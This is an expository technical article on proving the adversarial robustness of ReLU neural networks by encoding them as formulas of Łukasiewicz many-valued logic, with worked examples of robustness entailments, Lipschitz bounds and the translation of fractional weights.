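# Certifying the robustness of neural networks with many-valued logic

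## Small input changes, ReLU networks and Łukasiewicz logic

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units. Training adjusts the constants in these units using examples. Engineers use neural networks to label images, detect malware and, in prototype, keep aircraft from colliding. A network is robust if small changes to its input do not change its decision. Certifying robustness means proving that the decision stays the same for every input change up to a stated size.

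One way to prove that a network is robust uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can take any truth value from 0 to 1. This works because formulas of this logic and ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, compute the same sort of function, one whose graph consists of flat pieces that meet without gaps. Other methods bound the network's values with intervals or pass the problem to an arithmetic solver that splits it into cases. Another approach uses fuzzy-logic formulas during training to try to make the network robust from the start.

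Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can mathematically define recognising a cat in an image, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. Robustness is a more modest goal, which requires the network to give two nearly identical images the same label. It does not guarantee correctness, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

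### Failed attacks and proofs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that changes a person can hardly see can make a network mislabel an image. They found these changes by searching for the ones that most increased the network's error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, mislabel the image. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

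A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to make such examples with little computation. The method computes whether raising or lowering each input coordinate, such as a pixel, would increase the error, then moves every coordinate by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, it changed the label a well-known image classifier gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

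Their explanation is that small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average absolute value m. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, the sum increases by εmn. With thousands of inputs, this increase is large even though no input has changed by more than ε.

Random changes mostly cancel out in that sum, so random trials are a poor guide to the worst case. A tester who tries a million random perturbations may never come near one that causes a misclassification. The same cancellation occurs in training. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with two variants of random noise of size up to ε, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the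 error rate to 17.9%.

A cleverer search is more likely to find an adversarial example, which would show that the network is not robust at that input, but if the search finds none, one may still exist. A certificate is a proof that no change within the bound alters the decision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, obtain one by writing down, as a system of constraints, the claim that some input within the bound gets a different label. Any solution is an adversarial example, so a proof that the system has no solution is a certificate.

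A certification method is sound if it never calls a non-robust network robust, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Settling every case can take very long because the problem is NP-hard. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports that recent tools commonly give up completeness to stay sound and fast, so they sometimes fail to certify a robust network.

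### Local and global robustness

The size of an input change is measured throughout by the largest change in any single coordinate, which is the usual choice. So x′ lies within ε of x if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. For an image, this allows all the pixels to brighten or darken at once, each independently and by up to ε.

A network is locally robust at an input x, for a bound ε, if it makes the same decision for every x′ within ε of x as it does for x. Most tools check this property. Katz and colleagues note two drawbacks. A proof for one input need not apply to any of the infinitely many others, and someone has to choose ε for each input, since a point deep inside a class should tolerate larger changes than a point near its edge.

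The natural remedy is to require that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same decision. Without qualification, this requirement is too strong, because a network whose inputs vary continuously could meet it only by giving every input the same decision. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) observes that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two decisions, where a tiny change in the input can change the decision.

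Every usable definition of global robustness makes an exception near the decision boundary, but the exceptions differ. Katz and colleagues let the label change between nearby inputs, as long as the network's confidence in each label changes by less than a set amount. The 2024 definition by Athavale and colleagues covers every pair of nearby inputs in which at least one gets a high-confidence decision. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), Athavale, Teuber and colleagues found this too strict for some sensible networks and also offered a weaker version, which covers only pairs in which both inputs get high-confidence decisions. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that there is no agreed definition.

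Preto and Finger define the version of robustness that matters for the logical approach in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*. Their networks have one output f(x) between 0 and 1, and the decision is positive when f(x) ≥ 1/2. They fix a threshold a/b of at least 1/2 and call the network robust if, whenever f(x) ≥ a/b, every x′ within ε of x still has f(x′) ≥ 1/2. The distance between a/b and 1/2 is the margin. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs with 1/2 ≤ f(x) < a/b, or negative decisions, which need a mirror-image condition.

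Global robustness is much harder to prove in practice than local robustness because it compares two runs of the network and fixes neither input. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier methods verified the confidence-based property for networks of up to about 15 ReLU neurons, while their own method handles 500.

### Networks made of linear pieces

In a feedforward network the units, called neurons, stand in layers, and numbers flow in one direction from the input layer to the output layer. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit:

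ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU is active and outputs its total unchanged when that total is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. Each input produces a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. As long as that pattern holds, every neuron outputs either 0 or a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. The network is therefore one linear function (allowing a constant term) over the whole region of inputs that share the pattern. At the border between two regions, some neuron's total passes through 0, where the active and inactive rules give the same result, so the pieces meet without a jump. A network with k hidden neurons has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so the number of pieces is finite. It can still be very large, which accounts for much of the computation that exact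 verification requires.

Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, work with a particular class, the ReLU–TId networks. The inputs lie in [0, 1], the hidden layers use ReLU, and the output layer uses the truncated identity:

TId(x) = max(0, min(1, x))

This function leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower numbers to 0 and lowers higher numbers to 1, so the output stays in the same range as the inputs. This restriction loses little generality for yes-or-no decisions, and it means that every input and output is in the range of truth values used by Łukasiewicz logic.

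The smallest interesting example has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x1, x2) = TId(1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1))

The first hidden neuron outputs how much x1 exceeds x2, and the second outputs how much x2 exceeds x1. At most one of them is above 0 for any input, and their sum is the distance |x1 − x2|. Hence f(x1, x2) = 1 − |x1 − x2|. This always lies between 0 and 1, so the truncation never takes effect. The decision is positive when f is at least 1/2, that is, when the two inputs differ by at most 1/2.

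| Input (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | Output f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | positive |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | negative |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | positive, only just |

At (0.6, 0.5), the network's inputs differ by 0.1. The worst change raises x1 by ε and lowers x2 by ε, which widens the difference to 0.1 + 2ε. This stays within 1/2 as long as ε ≤ 0.2, so the network is locally robust at (0.6, 0.5) exactly when the bound is at most 0.2. The factor 2 is a small case of Goodfellow's sum, since two coordinates, each moved by ε, shift the total by 2ε. At (0.75, 0.25), any increase in x1, however small, turns the decision negative. The network therefore fails the version of global robustness that makes no exception near the boundary, because one such point is enough to violate it.

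We apply every method below to this network. Readers can work out the right answer by hand, so they can see what each method proves and what it misses. With only two hidden neurons, the network is too small to test how much computation each method needs.

### Łukasiewicz logic

Formulas of Łukasiewicz logic consist of propositional variables X1, X2, … joined by connectives. A valuation v assigns each variable a number in [0, 1], and two rules extend it to all formulas:

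- negation: v(¬φ) = 1 − v(φ)
- strong disjunction: v(φ ⊕ ψ) = min(1, v(φ) + v(ψ))

If the only values are 0 and 1, these are the ordinary "not" and "or". With values in between, ⊕ is addition capped at 1. If X has the value x, then X ⊕ X has the value min(1, 2x), whereas in ordinary logic "X or X" is equivalent to X. Joining n copies of a formula with ⊕ therefore multiplies its value by n, capped at 1.

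It is tempting to read a value such as 0.6 as a degree of belief or a probability. Here it is neither. As Preto and Finger set things up, the variables take the network's inputs as their values and the value of a formula is the network's output, so v(X1) = 0.6 means that the first input is the number 0.6. The probability reading would in any case break down at once. The contradiction "X and not X", written with the minimum connective ∧ defined below, has the value 0.5 when X does, while its probability would have to be 0. (People do often interpret the output of a binary classifier as the probability of a positive decision. That is a claim about the classifier, and the logic does not depend on it.)

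All other connectives are abbreviations built from ¬ and ⊕. In the table, a stands for v(φ) and b for v(ψ), and the last column gives the values when a = 0.7 and b = 0.4.

| Connective | Abbreviation for | Truth function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conjunction φ ⊙ ψ | ¬(¬φ ⊕ ¬ψ) | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.1 |
| Implication φ → ψ | ¬φ ⊕ ψ | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.7 |
| Maximum φ ∨ ψ | ¬(¬φ ⊕ ψ) ⊕ ψ | max(a, b) | 0.7 |
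| Minimum φ ∧ ψ | ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) | min(a, b) | 0.4 |
| Bi-implication φ ↔ ψ | (φ → ψ) ∧ (ψ → φ) | 1 − max(a − b, b − a) | 0.7 |
| Truncated subtraction φ ⊖ ψ | φ ⊙ ¬ψ | max(0, a − b) | 0.3 |

In the entry for the maximum, ¬φ ⊕ ψ has the value min(1, 1 − a + b), so its negation has the value max(0, a − b). Adding b gives the larger of a and b. Truncated subtraction, max(0, a − b), equals ReLU(a − b).

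Robustness statements rely mainly on implication. The value of an implication is 1 exactly when 1 − a + b ≥ 1, that is, when a ≤ b. Requiring φ → ψ to have the value 1 therefore means requiring v(φ) ≤ v(ψ), so a formula can express a statement such as "the output is at least the threshold". When the inequality fails, the value drops below 1 by a − b. In the table, a exceeds b by 0.3, so the implication has the value 0.7. Bi-implication measures closeness. Its value is 1 − |a − b|, which equals 1 when the two sides are equal and falls steadily as they move apart.

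A valuation satisfies a formula if it gives the formula a value of exactly 1. A formula is satisfiable if some valuation satisfies it, and valid if every valuation does. The formula Z ↔ ¬Z is a contradiction in ordinary logic, but in Łukasiewicz logic its value is 1 − |2z − 1|, where z is the value of Z. This equals 1 only when z = 1/2, so the formula is satisfiable but not valid. It can be used to represent the number 1/2, because requiring it to hold forces Z to take that value.

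Premises entail a conclusion if every valuation that satisfies all the premises also satisfies the conclusion. For instance, Z ↔ ¬Z and Z → X together entail X ⊕ X. The first premise fixes z at 1/2 and the second makes x at least 1/2, so the value of X ⊕ X, which is min(1, 2x), is 1. An entailment fails if some valuation gives every premise the value 1 and the conclusion a lower value. When the entailment expresses robustness, the values in that valuation include an adversarial example.

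In Łukasiewicz logic, unlike classical logic, φ can entail ψ even when φ → ψ is not valid. For example, X entails X ⊙ X, because if x is 1 then so is max(0, 2x − 1). But X → (X ⊙ X) is not valid, because at x = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0 and the implication has the value 0.5. Entailment considers only valuations under which every premise has the value 1. Robustness claims require this, since inputs outside the bound should not affect whether the claim holds.

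### McNaughton's theorem

Which functions can formulas of this logic express? Robert McNaughton answered the question in 1951. In the form that Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, give it, a function f from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] is the truth function of some formula if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. f is continuous;
2. there are finitely many linear functions m1x1 + … + mnxn + b, with whole numbers (possibly negative) for all the coefficients and for b, such that f agrees with one of them at every point.

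Such functions are now called McNaughton functions. Every formula defines one, because ¬ and ⊕ only add, subtract from 1 and cut off at 1. The less obvious result is that every McNaughton function has a formula.

The conditions also mean that no formula has the truth function x², which is curved, or x/3, which has a fractional coefficient. A formula also cannot compute the network's yes-or-no decision, because the decision jumps from 0 to 1 as the output crosses 1/2, so it has to be expressed in the logic as an inequality between the output and the threshold.

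Zhang and Bölcskei show that ReLU networks with whole-number weights and biases and outputs in [0, 1] compute the same functions as the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic. The example network has only the weights 1 and −1 and the biases 0 and 1, so it must have a formula. That formula is X1 ↔ X2, which is in the table of connectives. X1 → X2 has the value 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), and X2 → X1 has the value 1 − ReLU(x2 − x1). The smaller of the two is 1 − |x1 − x2|, which is both the value of X1 ↔ X2 and the network's output.

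Training rarely produces whole numbers. Even the small example network in Preto and Finger has a weight of 4/3 and a bias of 1/2. Fractions require either extra connectives that divide or side formulas that fix the fractional values. Preto and Finger call the second method representation modulo satisfiability. The network X1 ↔ X2 needs neither the extra connectives nor the side formulas.

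## Stating robustness as an entailment in Łukasiewicz logic

Robustness concerns two runs of the same network, one on an input x and one on a nearby input x′. Stating it in Łukasiewicz logic requires two copies of the formula that represents the network, premises that keep the two inputs close together, and a conclusion about the second output. Preto (2021), in *Semantics modulo satisfiability with applications*, combined these parts into one entailment, which he and Finger published in *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* (2023). The entailment is valid exactly when the network is robust, so a proof of the entailment certifies the network's robustness.

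### The encoding

Let f be a network with n inputs and one output, and let the pair ⟨φ, Φ⟩ represent it. The variables X1, …, Xn take the inputs as their values, and φ then has the value f(x1, …, xn) in every valuation that satisfies Φ. The set Φ contains the side formulas, and for the example network it is empty. With a bound ε = α/β and a threshold a/b, the premises are:

1. Φ and Φ′;
2. three formulas that fix the values of the variables Z(1/β), Z(1/b) and Z(1/2);
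3. Pᵢ → αZ(1/β), for each input i;
4. (X′ᵢ ↔ Xᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ) ∨ (X′ᵢ ↔ Xᵢ ⊖ Pᵢ), for each input i;
5. aZ(1/b) → φ.

The conclusion is Z(1/2) → φ′.

The second copy of the network, ⟨φ′, Φ′⟩, has a new variable X′ in place of each variable X of the first. In a short overview of their work, Preto and Finger mention only renaming the inputs, but the thesis also renames the auxiliary variables in Φ, which is necessary. For example, the function x/3 needs an auxiliary variable Z and the side formula Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X, together with a premise that keeps Z at or below 1/3. If both copies shared Z, x and x′ would both equal 3z, so that input could never change and the entailment would miss every attack on it.

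The formulas in the second item generalise Z ↔ ¬Z, which fixes Z at 1/2. For each denominator b, the premise Z(1/b) ↔ ¬(b − 1)Z(1/b) forces the variable Z(1/b) to have the value 1/b, where (b − 1)Z means b − 1 copies of Z joined by ⊕. If z is the value of the variable, the premise requires z = 1 − min(1, (b − 1)z). The sum (b − 1)z cannot reach 1, because z would then be 0 and so would the sum. So z = 1 − (b − 1)z, which gives z = 1/b. Joining a copies of the variable by ⊕ gives a formula with the value a/b.

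The variable Pᵢ is the size of the change to input i, and the third item limits it to ε. A truth value cannot be negative, so the fourth item has one part for an increase and one for a decrease. Because ⊕ stops at 1 and ⊖ stops at 0, the changed input stays between 0 and 1. When one of these limits reduces a change, the actual change is smaller than Pᵢ and so still within the bound. The thesis and *Logical Approximation and Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Lobo, Finger and Preto) write the decrease as ¬(Xᵢ → Pᵢ), which also has the value max(0, xᵢ − pᵢ).

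The "or" between the two parts has to be the maximum, ∨, which has the value 1 only if at least one side does. Strong disjunction, ⊕, adds the two values, so it would reach 1 even if both sides were only half true. Suppose x′ᵢ = xᵢ + d, with both inputs far enough from 0 and 1 for the limits not to matter. The two sides then have the values 1 − |d − pᵢ| and 1 − |d + pᵢ|, which add up to at least 1 whenever |d| and pᵢ are both at most 1/2. The premise with ⊕ would therefore allow changes of up to 1/2, however small the bound pᵢ.

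The last premise requires the first output to be at least a/b, and the conclusion requires the second to be at least 1/2.

Preto proves that the entailment is equivalent to robustness by translating between valuations and pairs of inputs. Any valuation that satisfies the premises contains two inputs within ε of each other, the first with an output of at least a/b. If the network is robust, the second output is at least 1/2 and the conclusion has the value 1. Conversely, any such pair of inputs yields a valuation that satisfies the premises, with Pᵢ set to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. This step relies on the definition of representation modulo satisfiability, which requires every input to have a valuation that satisfies Φ. If Φ excluded some inputs, the entailment would not cover them, and proving it would not certify the network's robustness.

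### Reachability

A simpler question is whether any input at all gives an output of at least a/b. Preto and Finger call this property reachability. The network has it exactly when the following formula is satisfiable, where ⋀Φ is the minimum of all the formulas in Φ:

⋀Φ ∧ (Z(1/b) ↔ ¬(b − 1)Z(1/b)) ∧ (aZ(1/b) → φ)

Replacing the last arrow with ↔ gives the test for an output of exactly a/b. The published versions omit the brackets around the last part, but Preto's proof treats it as a separate conjunct. It must be separate because, if the arrow applied to everything on its left, giving Z(1/b) the value 0 would satisfy the formula for any network.

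Repeating the test in a binary search over thresholds locates the network's highest output. Each test halves the remaining range, so k + 1 tests determine the maximum to within 2⁻ᵏ. The same search finds the largest ε for which the robustness entailment holds, because a network that is robust for one ε is robust for every smaller one.

Reachability also ensures that a robustness certificate is not vacuous. If no input gives an output of a/b or more, no valuation satisfies the premises of the robustness entailment, so the entailment is valid for every ε. For example, the rain-forecasting network in Preto's thesis has a maximum output of about 0.54, so with a threshold of 3/4 it would count as robust for every ε, even though the guarantee would apply to no input. This problem does not arise for the example network, whose output is 1 whenever x1 = x2.

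### Why the threshold must be above 1/2

With the threshold at 1/2, every positive decision would have to stay positive under perturbations of up to ε, even one on the decision boundary, such as the example network's decision at (0.75, 0.25). Every network that makes both positive and negative decisions has inputs on this boundary, because its output is continuous, so the entailment would fail for every ε above 0, however good the network is at its task.

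If the threshold a/b is above 1/2, the network is robust for some positive ε. A ReLU–TId network has finitely many linear pieces. Let L be the largest sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in any one piece. If no input coordinate moves by more than ε, the output falls by at most Lε, so the network is robust for every ε up to (a/b − 1/2)/L. How far the true bound lies above this value is an open question. Preto tested his rain network to a precision of 1/32 and found that it tolerated a change of about 0 with the threshold at 1/2 and about 1/32 with the threshold at 0.52.

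### The exact bound for the example network

The third and fourth premises can be replaced by a shorter one that does not use Pᵢ. The formula Xᵢ ↔ X′ᵢ has the value 1 − |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, and ¬αZ(1/β) has the value 1 − ε. The implication

¬αZ(1/β) → (Xᵢ ↔ X′ᵢ)

has the value 1 exactly when 1 − ε ≤ 1 − |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, that is, when |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε. One premise per input now does the work of two, with no extra variable and no disjunction. Preto and Finger's published encoding uses the longer form. The shorter one follows directly from the truth functions.

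The formula for the example network is X1 ↔ X2. With the threshold at 3/4 and ε = 1/8, the whole entailment has six premises:

- Z(1/2) ↔ ¬Z(1/2)
- Z(1/4) ↔ ¬3Z(1/4)
- Z(1/8) ↔ ¬7Z(1/8)
- ¬Z(1/8) → (X1 ↔ X1′)
- ¬Z(1/8) → (X2 ↔ X2′)
- 3Z(1/4) → (X1 ↔ X2)

The conclusion is Z(1/2) → (X1′ ↔ X2′).

To find every ε for which the entailment holds, start from the last premise. It requires 1 − |x1 − x2| ≥ 3/4, so the original inputs differ by at most 1/4. Each of them moves by at most ε, so

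|x1′ − x2′| ≤ |x1′ − x1| + |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x2′| ≤ 1/4 + 2ε.

The conclusion needs this difference to be at most 1/2, which is certain if ε ≤ 1/8.

No larger ε works. The inputs x1 = 0.625 and x2 = 0.375 differ by exactly 1/4. With ε = 0.15, they can move apart to 0.775 and 0.225, which differ by 0.55, so the output is 0.45 and the decision is negative. In this valuation every premise has the value 1 and the conclusion has the value 0.95. The same pair is a counterexample for any ε above 1/8, since moving the inputs apart by slightly more than 1/8 each makes their difference larger than 1/2. The entailment therefore holds exactly when ε ≤ 1/8.

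### Local robustness, several classes and negative decisions

From here on, a fraction inside a formula stands for the constant with that value, and the formulas that fix the constants are always among the premises. The last premise above is then written 3/4 → (X1 ↔ X2).

Preto and Finger published an encoding of only the first property in the table. The other encodings are derived here from the same definitions.

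| Property | Holds for the example network when | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions with output at least 3/4 survive | ε ≤ 1/8 | published |
| The decision at (0.6, 0.5) survives | ε ≤ 1/5 | derived |
| A class with a lead of at least 1/2 stays in front or ties | ε ≤ 1/8 | derived |
| Negative decisions with output at most 1/4 survive | ε < 1/8 | derived |
| No output of at least 3/4 has one of at most 1/4 nearby | ε < 1/4 | derived |

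To state local robustness, one adds premises that fix each Xᵢ to a coordinate of the data point. For (0.6, 0.5), these are X1 ↔ 3/5 and X2 ↔ 1/2. Running the network on this point gives 0.9, a positive decision, so the statement no longer needs the threshold premise or the first copy of the network and is about half as long. Its conclusion is still 1/2 → φ′, and it holds up to ε = 1/5, the bound found by hand in the previous section. This is larger than the global bound of 1/8 because 0.9 is well above the threshold. The coordinates must be rational, as 8-bit pixel values divided by 255 always are.

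A network that chooses among several classes has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. Preto and Finger's polynomial-size construction gives each output its own formula φₖ, and these formulas share one set Φ. Stating that class j still has the highest output requires an added premise c/d → (φⱼ ⊖ φₖ) for every other class k, which says that output j leads output k by at least c/d. The conclusion is the minimum of the formulas φ′ₖ → φ′ⱼ over all other classes k, so that none of them overtakes j. A full global guarantee needs one such entailment for each class.

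The simpler-looking formula (φₖ ⊕ c/d) → φⱼ does not always express the lead correctly, because strong disjunction stops at 1. When both outputs are 1, the formula has the value 1 even though class j has no lead. With this formula as its premise, the entailment would cover more inputs than intended and could reject a robust network.

Adding ¬(X1 ↔ X2) as a second output makes the example network a two-class network. The first output then exceeds the second by f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1. This difference is at least 1/2 exactly when f ≥ 3/4, so the bound for the first class is again 1/8. By symmetry, the second class has the same bound.

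Negative decisions are harder to handle because they involve a strict inequality. The natural requirement is that whenever f(x) ≤ 1 − a/b, every x′ within ε of x has f(x′) < 1/2. But if the network makes both decisions, no formula can have the value 1 exactly when f(x′) < 1/2. The truth function of a formula is continuous, so the set of valuations that give the formula the value 1 is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of outputs below 1/2 is not closed, since 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, … approaches 1/2, which is not below 1/2. Auxiliary variables don't help, because their values also stay in [0, 1], so any sequence of them has a convergent subsequence.

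The solution is to describe a failure of robustness instead of robustness itself. A failure consists of two inputs within ε of each other, with f(x) ≤ 1 − a/b and f(x′) ≥ 1/2. Neither inequality is strict, so formulas can express both. For the example network with threshold 3/4, the formulas are (X1 ↔ X2) → 1/4 and 1/2 → (X1′ ↔ X2′). Negative decisions are robust exactly when these two formulas, together with the premises that keep the inputs close, are unsatisfiable. Equivalently, the formulas and premises together entail X ⊙ ¬X, which always has the value 0, so a tool that proves entailments can still check whether negative decisions are robust.

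An output of at most 1/4 means that x1 and x2 differ by at least 3/4. Moving each by at most ε leaves a difference of at least 3/4 − 2ε. This must stay above 1/2, so ε must be strictly less than 1/8. At ε = 1/8, the input (7/8, 1/8) can become (3/4, 1/4), where the output is exactly 1/2 and the decision is positive. The weaker conclusion φ′ → 1/2 would still be entailed at ε = 1/8, so using it would wrongly certify this case.

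The last row of the table is the weaker definition by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, which covers only pairs of inputs that both get high-confidence decisions. It is also an unsatisfiability claim, with the premises 3/4 → φ and φ′ → 1/4. To satisfy both, the value would have to be at least 3/4 for one input and at most 1/4 for the other, a change of at least 1/2. The permitted change is about twice as large as in the other global versions, but a confident positive decision may now turn into a hesitant negative one.

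### Why one implication cannot replace the entailment

An entailment can hold even when the matching implication is not valid, as the example of X and X ⊙ X showed. The example network with ε = 1/8 shows that the same is true for robustness. Suppose x1 changes from 0.65 to 0.825 and x2 from 0.35 to 0.175. Each input has moved by 0.175, which is 0.05 too much, and the original output is 0.7, which is 0.05 too low. The two closeness premises and the threshold premise therefore each have the value 0.95. The new output is 0.35, so the conclusion has the value 0.85. An implication from the minimum of the premises to the conclusion has the value 0.9, so it is not valid. But this case is irrelevant to robustness, because the inputs moved by more than the bound and the original output is below the threshold.

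Strong conjunction can account for the way the three small violations add up. Let Aⁿ stand for n copies of A joined by ⊙. If A has the value 1 − δ, then Aⁿ has the value max(0, 1 − nδ). Let A be the minimum of the three premises and C the conclusion, and keep the constants fixed. At the inputs above, A² has the value 0.9, which is still higher than the value of C, but A³ and C both have the value 0.85. A³ → C has the value 1 everywhere, because if no premise falls short of 1 by more than δ, the changed inputs differ by at most 1/2 + 3δ, and C has a value of at least 1 − 3δ.

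For every valid entailment with finitely many premises, some n makes Aⁿ → C valid, where A is now the minimum of the premises. Both A and C are piecewise linear, so we can divide the space of valuations into finitely many flat-sided cells on which both are linear. The formula Aⁿ → C is valid exactly when n(1 − A) ≥ 1 − C for every valuation. At any corner of a cell where A is 1, C is also 1 because the entailment is valid, so the inequality holds for every n. At every other corner, 1 − A is positive, so the inequality holds for large enough n. Since there are finitely many corners, one n works for all of them, and the inequality then holds throughout each cell because both sides are linear there. Conversely, if Aⁿ → C is valid, then A entails C, since Aⁿ is 1 whenever A is.

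Logicians call this equivalence the local deduction theorem, "local" because n depends on the formulas. A steep network may need a large n, since a small excess in the input can cause a large drop in the output. The value of n is also not known in advance, and trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never end if the network were not robust.

Classical logic avoids the problem through the law of contraction, φ → (φ ⊙ φ), by which one copy of a premise implies any number of copies. Cintula and Noguera's *Mathematical Fuzzy Logic* includes an exercise to prove that removing contraction from a certain axiom system leaves an axiom system for Łukasiewicz logic.

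### Robustness as a limit on slope

Some useful statements about networks are valid implications, and they hold for changes of every size at once. For a network with two inputs and an empty Φ, consider the formula

(X1 ↔ X1′) ⊙ (X2 ↔ X2′) → (φ ↔ φ′).

Let d1 and d2 be the distances by which the two inputs change. The left side has the value max(0, 1 − d1 − d2) and the right side has the value 1 − |f(x) − f(x′)|. The output can never change by more than 1, so the formula is valid exactly when

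|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d1 + d2

for all pairs of inputs. The output then changes by no more than the sum of the input changes. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if some constant k limits its change to k times the change in its input, and here k = 1.

In ordinary logic, the corresponding formula expresses congruence: equivalent inputs give equivalent outputs. Equivalence has degrees in Łukasiewicz logic, and congruence becomes a limit on how fast the output can change. *Graded dominance and related graded properties of fuzzy connectives* (Běhounek, Bodenhofer and colleagues, 2011) covers a generalized Lipschitz property, among other graded properties.

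Repeating the premises gives larger constants. The formula (X1 ↔ X1′)ᵏ has the value max(0, 1 − kd1), so with k copies of each premise the implication is valid exactly when |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ k(d1 + d2). Using different numbers of copies for different inputs limits the network's sensitivity to each input separately. If Φ is not empty, the implication must follow from Φ and Φ′ together.

A Lipschitz constant k gives a robustness bound. If each of n inputs changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most knε, so the decision stays the same as long as knε is no greater than the margin a/b − 1/2. The example network has k = 1, because |x1 − x2| cannot change by more than d1 + d2. With two inputs and a margin of 1/4, this again gives ε ≤ 1/8. A single valid formula also gives a bound for every other threshold, since only the margin changes.

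If φ contains only ¬ and ⊕, counting the occurrences of each variable gives one valid constant. Negation preserves the size of a change, and ⊕ at most adds the changes on its two sides, so it is enough to take as many copies of Xᵢ ↔ X′ᵢ as there are occurrences of Xᵢ in φ. This count is often higher than necessary. For example, X1 ↔ X2 contains each variable three times when written out in full according to the table of connectives, so the count gives k = 3 and a bound of only 1/24.

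Even the smallest Lipschitz constant can give a bound that is too small, because the constant depends on the steepest part of the function, wherever that is. The one-input network g(x) = TId(ReLU(x) + ReLU(4x − 3)) outputs x up to x = 3/4, then rises five times as fast until it reaches 1 at x = 4/5. With the threshold at 3/4, the relevant inputs are those from 3/4 upwards, and they can fall by 1/4 before the decision changes. The robustness entailment therefore holds for every ε up to 1/4, but the smallest Lipschitz constant, 5, guarantees robustness only up to 1/20.

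## Translating a trained network into formulas

The robustness entailment requires a pair ⟨φ, Φ⟩ that represents the network. Trained weights such as 0.37 are fractions, which plain formulas cannot have as coefficients, so a translation has to represent them another way while keeping the formulas short enough to use.

The network E, which Preto and Finger use as their illustration, has the fractions that the example network lacks:

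E(x1, x2) = TId(ReLU(4/3·x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1/2) + 1/2)

At the input (1/8, 1/2), the first hidden neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1/8, so the network outputs 5/8.

### Fractions by division and by side formulas

The direct remedy is to add division to the language. Rational Łukasiewicz logic, which Brunella Gerla described in 2001, has a connective δₙ for every positive whole number n, with v(δₙφ) = v(φ)/n. Its formulas express exactly the rational McNaughton functions, whose coefficients may be fractions.

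Zhang and Bölcskei use division to write a formula for a neuron with fractional weights. Let z be the neuron's total and s the least common multiple of the denominators in its weights and bias. Then

s·TId(z) = TId(sz) + TId(sz − 1) + … + TId(sz − (s − 1)).

For example, with z = 0.5 and s = 3, this is 1.5 = 1 + 0.5 + 0. For TId(4/3·x1 − x2), s is 3, and the three functions TId(4x1 − 3x2 − i), with i = 0, 1 and 2, have whole-number coefficients. Each therefore has a plain formula τᵢ, and the neuron has the formula δ₃τ₀ ⊕ δ₃τ₁ ⊕ δ₃τ₂. The number of parts equals s, so weights given to three decimal places can require a thousand parts.

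Representation modulo satisfiability keeps to plain Łukasiewicz logic, for which solvers already exist, and puts the fractions into side formulas. The constant 1/b needs only the formula Z ↔ ¬(b − 1)Z from the previous section. The function x/3 needs two formulas, 3Z ↔ X and Z → 1/3. The first requires min(1, 3z) = x, which determines z unless x is 1. In that case, every z from 1/3 to 1 satisfies the equation, and the second formula excludes all of them except 1/3.

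A similar construction works for every truncated linear function, meaning TId applied to a weighted sum plus a constant, but the cap in ⊕ can cause an error. For example, the formula (X1 ⊕ X1) ⊖ X2 does not represent TId(2x1 − x2). At x1 = x2 = 1 its value is 0 instead of 1, because ⊕ reduces 2x1 from 2 to 1 before the subtraction. Preto and Finger's construction avoids this by first computing a whole number β that is at least the sum of the positive coefficients and at least the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Dividing every term by β keeps both sums at or below 1, so the cap does not change them. The construction then subtracts and multiplies the result by β. In the example, β = 2 and the formula is 2(X1 ⊖ Z), where the variable Z stands for x2/2. Its value is min(1, 2·max(0, x1 − x2/2)), which equals TId(2x1 − x2).

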